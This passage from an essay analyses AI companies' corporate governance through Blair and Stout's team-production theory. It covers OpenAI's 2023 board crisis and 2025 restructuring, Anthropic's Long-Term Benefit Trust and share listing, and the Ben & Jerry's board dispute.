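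A mediating hierarch's job is to keep the contributors together, so it could hardly give that answer. OpenAI's directors were what Fried and Reiter call mission guardians, directors who are not chosen by investors and can put a company's mission above investors' returns. If a project would bring the contributors a surplus of 40 but expose outsiders to harm worth 100, and the company will never have to pay for that harm, a board that maximizes the team's joint welfare goes ahead. A mission guardian stops the project, even if the company collapses as a result.

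But stopping the project doesn't help if the staff can continue the same work at another company. The guardian then sacrifices the 40, and outsiders still face the 100.

A guardian can also attract contributors. A safety-minded researcher may be more willing to spend years at a lab if she trusts the board not to abandon the mission for profit. Hwang and Lund (2025), in *Purpose and Nonprofit Enterprise*, argue that a sincere purpose can motivate employees and partly substitute for shareholder oversight, and that giving up profit makes the purpose believable. A guardian therefore offers people who join for the mission much the same reassurance that Blair and Stout's board offers people who join for a share of the surplus.

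It is more puzzling that ordinary investors put in billions under a board that was free to wipe out their investment. Blair and Stout's theory suggests they should not have invested. Part of the explanation is that Microsoft had protected itself by contract. Besides its veto, it had a commercial license to OpenAI's technology and the exclusive right to supply OpenAI's cloud computing. Hood expected far more money from the cloud business than from the capped investment. This supports the critics who told Blair and Stout that contributors can protect themselves more than it supports the theory.

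### Skills that could leave together

The board's hold over the employees depended on what they would lose by leaving. Suppose an engineer's work is worth 100 at OpenAI, because she knows its systems and its people, and 40 at a company where she knows nobody. If she leaves alone, she gives up 60. If most of her colleagues come too, her work may be worth 95 and she gives up only 5, because her skills are specific to the team and the team can leave the company.

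The letter may have been powerful because each signature made leaving look less risky to everyone else, and staying look worse, since an engineer who remained might have had nobody to work with. Microsoft's offer removed most of the other drawbacks of leaving. Unvested shares normally tie employees to a company, but not if a buyer with $25 billion is prepared to replace the shares.

The directors still controlled OpenAI's assets, including its code and trained models. In the theory, this control gives a board its authority because contributors cannot be productive without the assets. But OpenAI's most important contributors could take much of what was valuable with them, and Microsoft already had a license to the technology. Newsday reported at the time that OpenAI could all but disappear without its workforce.

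Nobody knows how many of the employees who signed the letter would have left for Microsoft. Signing a letter is much easier than changing employers, and the board, evidently unwilling to risk the departures, gave way before anyone had to choose. McDonnell and Rozenshtein think that many of the top researchers would have followed Altman if he had stayed at Microsoft.

### The superstakeholder argument

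*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* attributes the employees' behavior to how OpenAI paid them. It starts from the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales's theory of "amoral drift", which explains how listed companies lose their social commitments. Suppose a bidder offers a high price for a clean company, planning to raise profits by polluting. Each shareholder may dislike pollution, but she sells because she knows her few shares will not decide the outcome. Boards that foresee such bids start polluting first, to keep the share price up and the bidder away.

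OpenAI had no scattered shareholders to worry about. According to the chapter, it and Anthropic defended themselves against the wrong people, because the greater danger came from "superstakeholders," employees and suppliers who are essential to the company and also have a large stake in its future profits. An ordinary salaried employee has reason to dislike big risks, because she may lose her job if they go wrong and gets little extra if they go well. If the company also gives her shares that could make her rich, she may prefer to take those risks. Unlike most shareholders, she can also seriously harm the company by leaving.

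Microsoft had the same combination of motive and power, because it stood to gain from OpenAI's growth and ran the computers OpenAI used. Altman once told an interviewer that OpenAI's work would be "effectively paralyzed" if Microsoft cut it off.

Start-ups create superstakeholders by paying scarce engineers in shares, because they lack the cash to match what the engineers could earn elsewhere and banks are reluctant to lend to them. The chapter suggests granting more shares if the company meets safety goals and fewer if it misses them. In Blair and Stout's terms, this would bring part of the mission into the team's joint welfare. But somebody has to measure safety, and shares that vest in three years will not restrain a researcher whose work turns out to be dangerous twenty years later. Another proposal is to pay staff in cash raised from bonds that the company need not repay if it meets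 its social goals, though few investors may want to buy such bonds.

The argument is persuasive about the employees' power but less so about their motives. The chapter's account of the crisis is admittedly partly speculation. In their letter, the employees accused the directors of incompetence and of undermining the mission, and some of them surely meant it. Market Basket's staff also revolted over the dismissal of a chief executive, though they had no start-up shares about to make them millionaires. Shares probably made OpenAI's employees angrier, and Microsoft's job offers made their anger much harder to ignore.

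### Duty, process or a broken team

Some scholars of nonprofit law would instead judge the directors by how well they protected OpenAI's charitable purpose. Aprill, Chan Loui and Horwitz, in *The Untold Nonprofit Story of OpenAI*, warn that if OpenAI neglects its obligations as a charity, its for-profit subsidiaries could put profit ahead of that purpose. On this view, directors who believed that the chief executive was withholding information from them had good reason to remove him, whatever investors and staff preferred. Toner later said the removal was meant to strengthen OpenAI and make it more able to achieve its mission.

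This is a good defense of the board's right to act but, given the outcome, a weak one of its decision. Altman stayed, while Sutskever and Murati, whom reporters counted among the more safety-minded leaders, eventually left to found competing companies. Toner and McCauley later warned, in remarks quoted by TIME, that society must not leave the roll-out of AI solely to private companies.

Others blame the way the directors carried out the dismissal. The Economist's *OpenAI's weird governance structure meant investors had no say* called the dismissal "amateurish." The directors gave their interim chief executive less than a day's notice and their largest investor almost none. They refused to give specific reasons in public, and Fortune (2023) reported that the company told staff the dismissal was not over "malfeasance." Employees had little reason to side with directors who would not tell them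 what Altman had done.

Nadella's deposition partly supports this explanation. He testified that hiring the team was "definitely not my preferred thing," and that he mainly feared losing them to a competitor. If the board had prepared Microsoft and the senior staff, it might not have faced a rival offer. But preparing them would also have been risky, since anyone the directors consulted could have warned Altman.

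The episode also partly supports Blair and Stout's warning that directors who push an essential group too far may lose their seats, as three of these four did. But Blair and Stout expected that risk to restrain directors beforehand, and it did not restrain these four. They had little or no money in the company and a duty that might even justify destroying it, so they had less reason than most directors to be careful with the team.

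Microsoft could not outvote a single director, and its money mattered mostly because it gave the employees somewhere to go. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, therefore gave capital slightly too much credit when he summed up the result in Fortune after the 2026 verdict as "The capital won." Bad process is the best explanation for why so many people signed the letter, which worked because they could leave together.

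### The October 2025 restructuring

In December 2024, OpenAI announced a plan to end the nonprofit's control. The business would become a public benefit corporation with no cap on profits, and the nonprofit would be one large shareholder among several. The Japanese investor SoftBank had made new funding conditional on removing the cap. In the open letter *Not for Private Gain* (2025), legal scholars, nonprofit representatives and former employees urged the attorneys general of California and Delaware to oppose the plan. In May 2025, after talks with both attorneys general, OpenAI agreed to keep the nonprofit in control but still dropped the cap. In a letter to employees, quoted in The Flaw's *Fiduciary Duties, Public Benefit, and Profits*, Altman said OpenAI was moving to "a normal capital structure where everyone has stock." A Microsoft executive confirmed in a deposition that the change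 also needed Microsoft's approval.

The new structure took effect in October 2025. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, owns 26% of OpenAI Group PBC and may receive more shares if the company reaches a certain value. Microsoft owns 27%, and other investors and current and former employees own 47%.

The Foundation appoints every director of the company and can remove any of them. The other shareholders can remove up to a third of the board in any 12 months, if holders of two-thirds of their votes agree. They own 74% of the company, so if votes are proportional to stakes, removing a director takes the votes of about 49%. Without Microsoft they have only 47%, so they would need its support. The Foundation could then appoint the replacement. On paper, the board therefore remains about as independent of investors as it was in 2023. It is also less dominated by executives. Altman is the only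 executive among the Foundation's eight directors, seven of whom also sit on the company's board.

The rules on what goals directors should pursue have changed more. On ordinary business, directors now have the usual duty of a public benefit corporation's board to balance several interests. This is nearer to a mediator's job, although they must still weigh the interests of people who have invested nothing. On safety and security, the company's charter allows them to consider only the mission, so they must act as guardians.

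Many decisions could be treated as either ordinary business or safety issues. Releasing a model early, for example, might bring in a lot of revenue but also carry some risk of misuse. The revenue counts if the directors treat the release as ordinary business, but not if they treat it as a safety issue. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee strongly influences that choice, because the attorneys general define safety issues to include everything the committee decides. The committee can order safeguards or halt a release, even when the model's risk is within OpenAI's own limits. Its chair must be a Foundation director who does not sit on the company's board. Fan and Nguyen would have the law require a safety committee on the board of every AI start-up.

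The attorneys general can step in if the Foundation neglects its mission, but Fried and Reiter doubt that these officials have the will or the means to do so effectively. Fried and Reiter also point out that the Foundation's directors have a new reason to care about profit, because company profits increase the value of the Foundation's stake and the directors decide which causes to support with the money. This temptation is mild compared with that of owning shares, and the ban on self-dealing does not cover it.

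The restructuring did not make it harder for a whole team to leave. Uncapped shares give each employee more to lose by resigning, but a rich competitor can offer to make up the loss, as Microsoft did in 2023. The shares also give employees a stronger interest in profit, which makes the superstakeholder problem worse. Fried and Reiter expect no repeat of 2023 in the near future, partly because the directors know that key engineers could take an abandoned project elsewhere. The safety committee faces the same difficulty when it considers halting a release that most of the staff support.

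## Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, before and after the share listing

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic as a for-profit company in 2021. OpenAI had guardians because it began as a charity, but Anthropic chose to create its own, the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The Trust has a narrower job than OpenAI's guardians, who sit on the board and make decisions. It elects most of Anthropic's directors and leaves the decisions to them.

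### A shareholder with nothing to gain

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is a purpose trust, which has an aim instead of beneficiaries. Most trusts hold property for named beneficiaries, who can sue the trustees for mismanaging it. The aim of Anthropic's trust matches the company's own public benefit purpose, which is to "responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI for the long-term benefit ..." (*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023).

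Because the trust has no beneficiaries, someone else must be able to sue the trustees. The trust agreement gives this right to the company and to groups of shareholders who have held a large enough stake for long enough, but not to members of the public. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* repeats an unverified explanation that such clauses are normal in Delaware and matter only if the trustees break the trust's rules.

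The trust's power comes from a class of stock, Class T, which Anthropic created in 2023 at the close of its Series C funding round. Class T pays no dividends, but it lets the trust elect and remove some of the directors. The number of directors the trust could elect was to rise in steps to a majority by 2027. According to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner 2026), the trust has had the right to elect four of the seven directors since February 2026, though its choice for one of those seats needs additional approval.

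For most of 2026 the trust did not fill all the board seats it was entitled to. Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis, joined the board in April, and Jay Kreps, another of the trust's directors, resigned in May. Kreps's seat was still empty in early October, when *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) counted three directors chosen by the trust and three by shareholders. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie. By that count, the trust's directors outnumbered the others for only about a month.

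The trust has five seats. Trustees elect their own successors and serve one-year terms, renewable indefinitely. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, lists four trustees: Neil Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

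*Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that Anthropic, in its filing for the share listing, denied the trustees authority over strategy and day-to-day management. The company must warn the trust before certain steps, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else, and the trust's directors could then try to stop those steps.

The trust is not publicly known to have removed a director or used its powers against management. The trustees may have agreed with management, or settled any disagreements in private. They may also have been reluctant to test a power that others could take away.

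### Who can end the trust

Anthropic describes the trust as an experiment. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that, as a "failsafe," a large enough supermajority of shareholders can change the trust or its powers without the trustees' consent.

It has been hard to establish how large a majority shareholders would need to override the trust. Longterm Wiki records that under an older version of the company's certificate, changing the provisions on the trust required 85% of the voting power, or an alternative set of approvals that included 75% of the founders' voting stock. By October 2026, loops could find no clause in the certificate that let shareholders override the trust. Converting Class T into ordinary stock required the trust's consent. loops concluded that any power to dissolve the trust must be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published.

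Anthropic then listed its shares. When the offering closed on November 20, Anthropic (2026) had sold 1.127 billion shares at $83 each. The company now has five classes of stock:

| Class | Main holders | Claim on profits | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public and the founders | Yes | 49.9% of the general vote |
| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | Yes | None, unless the law requires it |
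| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | No | 50.1% of the general vote |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | No | Elects four of the seven directors |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | No | A few limited matters |

The general vote elects the other three directors and settles most shareholder proposals, so the founders win whenever most of them agree. If they cannot agree, their share of the vote normally follows the Class A vote. The founders lose that share after 90 days with fewer than three of them remaining at the company, while Class T has no expiry date.

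The listing also changed who may be able to overrule the trust. Mowshowitz reads the filing as allowing the founders and employees to do so together. Outside investors now have less power under any rule that counts general votes, because they cannot reach even a simple majority without the founders. If the old 85% threshold applied to today's general vote, the founders would need another 34.9 percentage points, or about 70% of the Class A votes. On these terms, the failsafe that was created to protect investors mainly protects the people who run the company.

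KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic's stated reason for planning for the end of Class T is to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change." Even if someone with no commitment to the mission acquired the stock, the directors would have to follow the company's public benefit provisions.

### How close the trust comes to a neutral third party

The answers to Blair and Stout's five questions for Anthropic, like those for OpenAI, are inferences from the 1999 article.

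Anthropic's founders, employees and investors have made much the same firm-specific investments as their counterparts at OpenAI.

The trustees also have limited scope to enrich themselves. Anthropic (2026) said when announcing Bernanke's appointment that trustees hold no equity and are independent of management and investors. A trustee who elects a cautious director therefore loses no money if the share price falls. The trustees resemble Rajan and Zingales's third party more closely in this respect than most company directors do.

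The board, not the trustees, divides the surplus. Its members include Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, who is the company's president and chairs the board. Each co-founder owns about 240 million Class A shares, worth roughly $20 billion at the offer price. They have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which reduces their personal interest in the share price but would still leave each of them with about $4 billion.

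The board is much more independent of investors than of the founders. Because the trust controls most board seats, Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a "controlled company" and does not require it to have an independent nominating committee. Anthropic used this exemption to put co-founder Daniela Amodei on the committee. The trustees must notify the same committee before they appoint a new trustee, so she learns of appointments in advance but cannot veto them.

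The listing makes it cheaper for employees to leave. Suppose an engineer fully owns $5 million in shares and will receive another $2 million only if she stays. While Anthropic was private, she could usually sell the $5 million only when the company arranged a sale. Once any restrictions on selling after the listing expire, she can sell on any trading day, and a competitor that wants to hire her has to replace only the $2 million.

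The purpose of Anthropic's board is closer to the theory than that of OpenAI's board was in 2023. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the usual balancing duty of a public benefit corporation's directors. This duty is close to the mediating role Blair and Stout give the board, except that it extends to people outside the team. Anthropic has also set aside about 5% of its stock in a Public Benefit Fund.

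The trust, however, exists to protect the mission, and it appoints directors to do something close to a mediator's job. Those directors could balance the interests fairly and still lose their seats because the trustees wanted more weight on safety.

### Inside or outside the theory

Blair and Stout treat a listed company as private if one shareholder or group effectively controls it (note 74). Read literally, this puts Anthropic outside their theory because the trust is its controlling shareholder. The founders' 50.1% gives them less control than a majority usually would because it elects only three directors.

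The limit exists because a controlling owner can use the board to take the surplus from everyone else. That reason does not seem to apply to the trust, which has no claim on profits and whose trustees own no shares. If nobody could remove the trust, Anthropic would be a reasonable example of a mediating hierarchy despite the founders' vote.

If Mowshowitz is right, though, the founders and employees can overrule the trust when they act together. Both groups are on the team and want a share of the surplus. They might use this power only rarely, and needing each other's agreement restrains them, but a mediator is not independent of parties who can together dismiss it. This places Anthropic outside the theory in substance as well, although less far outside than a company whose founder can appoint the whole board.

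Anthropic warned investors in its filing that Class A holders would generally be unable to affect the outcome of any vote, but they still bought nearly $120 billion of stock, counting a private sale to business partners. This fits Blair and Stout's claim that shareholders will invest without control, although the ease of selling listed shares may again explain much of their willingness to buy.

### Suppliers that own shares and lend money

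After the offering, Amazon owned 14.6% of Anthropic and Google 13.4%, in shares that normally carry no votes. Google's stake includes the shares it bought in the private sale, in which Google, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Micron, Microsoft and TSMC Partners bought $26 billion of non-voting stock in total. Five of these seven companies sell Anthropic chips or computing capacity, directly or through partners. They have the combination of motive and power that makes a company a superstakeholder.

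Broadcom provides Anthropic with computing equipment, offers loans to help it pay the rent on that equipment, and bought about $1 billion of its stock. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, reports that the interest on the loans compounds instead of falling due in cash. If Anthropic failed, Broadcom could redirect many of its chips to another customer but not the money it had already lent, so in Blair and Stout's terms it belongs to the team more as a lender than as a manufacturer.

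Contracts can give suppliers influence that their shares do not. According to Rijo, Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets. If the board delayed a model for safety reasons and revenue fell short, Google might be able to withhold money without casting a vote. Google also sells competing models, so it might mind the delay less than other shareholders would. Zinner cautions that such rights do not show that any supplier has used them to pressure Anthropic.

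The listing has made this kind of pressure less urgent. Anthropic expects to keep about $117 billion from the sales, more than the roughly $70.7 billion of contractual commitments due in the 12 months after September 30. But its commitments over a longer period total roughly $900 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, and it has to pay them even if it stops releasing models. A board chosen entirely by the trust would face the same bills, so the trust's majority cannot protect the company from this pressure.

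### The Ben & Jerry's precedent

Fried and Reiter worry that guardians may do too much. They know of only three companies in which guardians could override investors to pursue a mission that conflicts sharply with profit: OpenAI, Anthropic and the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's.

By 1999, Ben & Jerry's shares had fallen nearly 50% from their peak. The consumer goods company Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's the next year and, to secure the deal, agreed to an 11-member board on which nine directors would choose their own successors. The board protected Ben & Jerry's social mission and brand, while Unilever appointed the chief executive and controlled finance and operations. For two decades, the two sides kept their disputes private. The directors later said that in 2008 they had persuaded Unilever not to close a plant in Vermont.

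In July 2021, Ben & Jerry's board decided not to renew the license of the company that made and sold its ice cream in Israel, because the board objected to sales in the West Bank. Several US states sold their Unilever securities, an activist investor intervened, and both sides went to court. During the dispute, Unilever lost billions of dollars in market value, far more than Ben & Jerry's was worth. In 2022, Unilever gave the Israeli licensee everything he needed to keep selling permanently in Israel and the territories it controls. The directors had hurt investors and achieved the opposite of what they wanted. Fried and Reiter call this "double trouble" and see the same pattern in OpenAI's failed dismissal of Altman.

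Fried and Reiter trace the problem to the guardians' position as "agents without principals." Investors cannot replace such guardians, and no pay scheme can reliably reward them for something as open-ended as benefiting society. A clause that lets a supermajority of shareholders remove the guardians, which Fried and Reiter call a "kill switch," limits what investors can lose but makes it harder for guardians to protect the public. Fried and Reiter favor the clause as protection for investors but say they do not know whether society is better off with guardians at OpenAI whom investors cannot remove.

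Two failures are not much evidence, and the Ben & Jerry's arrangement lasted 20 years before it broke down. Its directors also had an unusual combination of powers. They could start a public fight over the brand, but Unilever ran the business and could work around them. The board of Anthropic controls the whole company. (Fried has been an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected to one of the disputes the article discusses.)

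The phrase "agents without principals" would also describe Blair and Stout's board, but a guardian may lack the mediator's reason to hold the team together. Fried and Reiter's evidence is therefore a stronger argument against guardians than against independent boards in general.

### The opposite worry

The more common criticism is that guardians will do too little. Fried and Reiter cite, among other works, Gad Weiss's 2025 working paper, *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups*. Weiss notes that venture capitalists provide money in stages, so they can press a start-up to make safety a lower priority before they pay the next installment. Technology companies with influence over a start-up can apply similar pressure. A founder whom the start-up badly needs can also block a focus on safety that he dislikes, and like the investors and technology companies, he does not have to remove a guardian to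 get his way.

At Anthropic, the listing has weakened the first kind of pressure and strengthened the founders. A removal clause adds to the founders' influence even if nobody uses it, because trustees who expect to lose a confrontation have a reason to avoid one. Employees also have influence because they hold votes and could threaten to leave, as OpenAI's did.

Anthropic says it wanted directors to have the incentives and accountability to balance profit and public benefit "at key junctures" when its decisions would have consequences far beyond the company. It says it included the failsafe because the trust was untested, and gave the founders their special vote because it considers them "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission."

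These reasons best support the design as a plan for succession. While the founders remain committed to the mission, the trust has little to correct. After most of them leave, their special share disappears, and Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic. The design is much weaker if the founders stay but become less committed to the mission, for example because a competitor is about to overtake them. The trust would then need to act against the founders, who could overrule it with only the employees' support.

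### Two proposals for other labs

Fan and Nguyen's mandatory safety committee would not give any group control of the board, so it is compatible with Blair and Stout's warning. Anthropic already has a safety and risk committee, whose two members, Narasimhan and former White House official Chris Liddell, hold seats that the trust fills. But at a start-up where founders and investors choose every director, they would also choose the committee. The main advantage of a legal requirement is that it would apply to competitors. Fried and Reiter point out that if only one or two labs have guardians, other companies will rush to take the profitable work those labs refuse.

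A proposal in the *Brooklyn Law Review* would give AI companies a second board modeled on the German supervisory board, which appoints and oversees the managers. In the largest German companies, employees and shareholders each elect half of its members. Blair and Stout would probably object to copying those elections, because they thought directors chosen by rival groups would fight for their own voters instead of mediating between the groups. Employee seats would also give more power to employees, whose shares may make them favor faster growth. A supervisory board would fit the theory better if nobody with a claim on the surplus could elect or remove its members.
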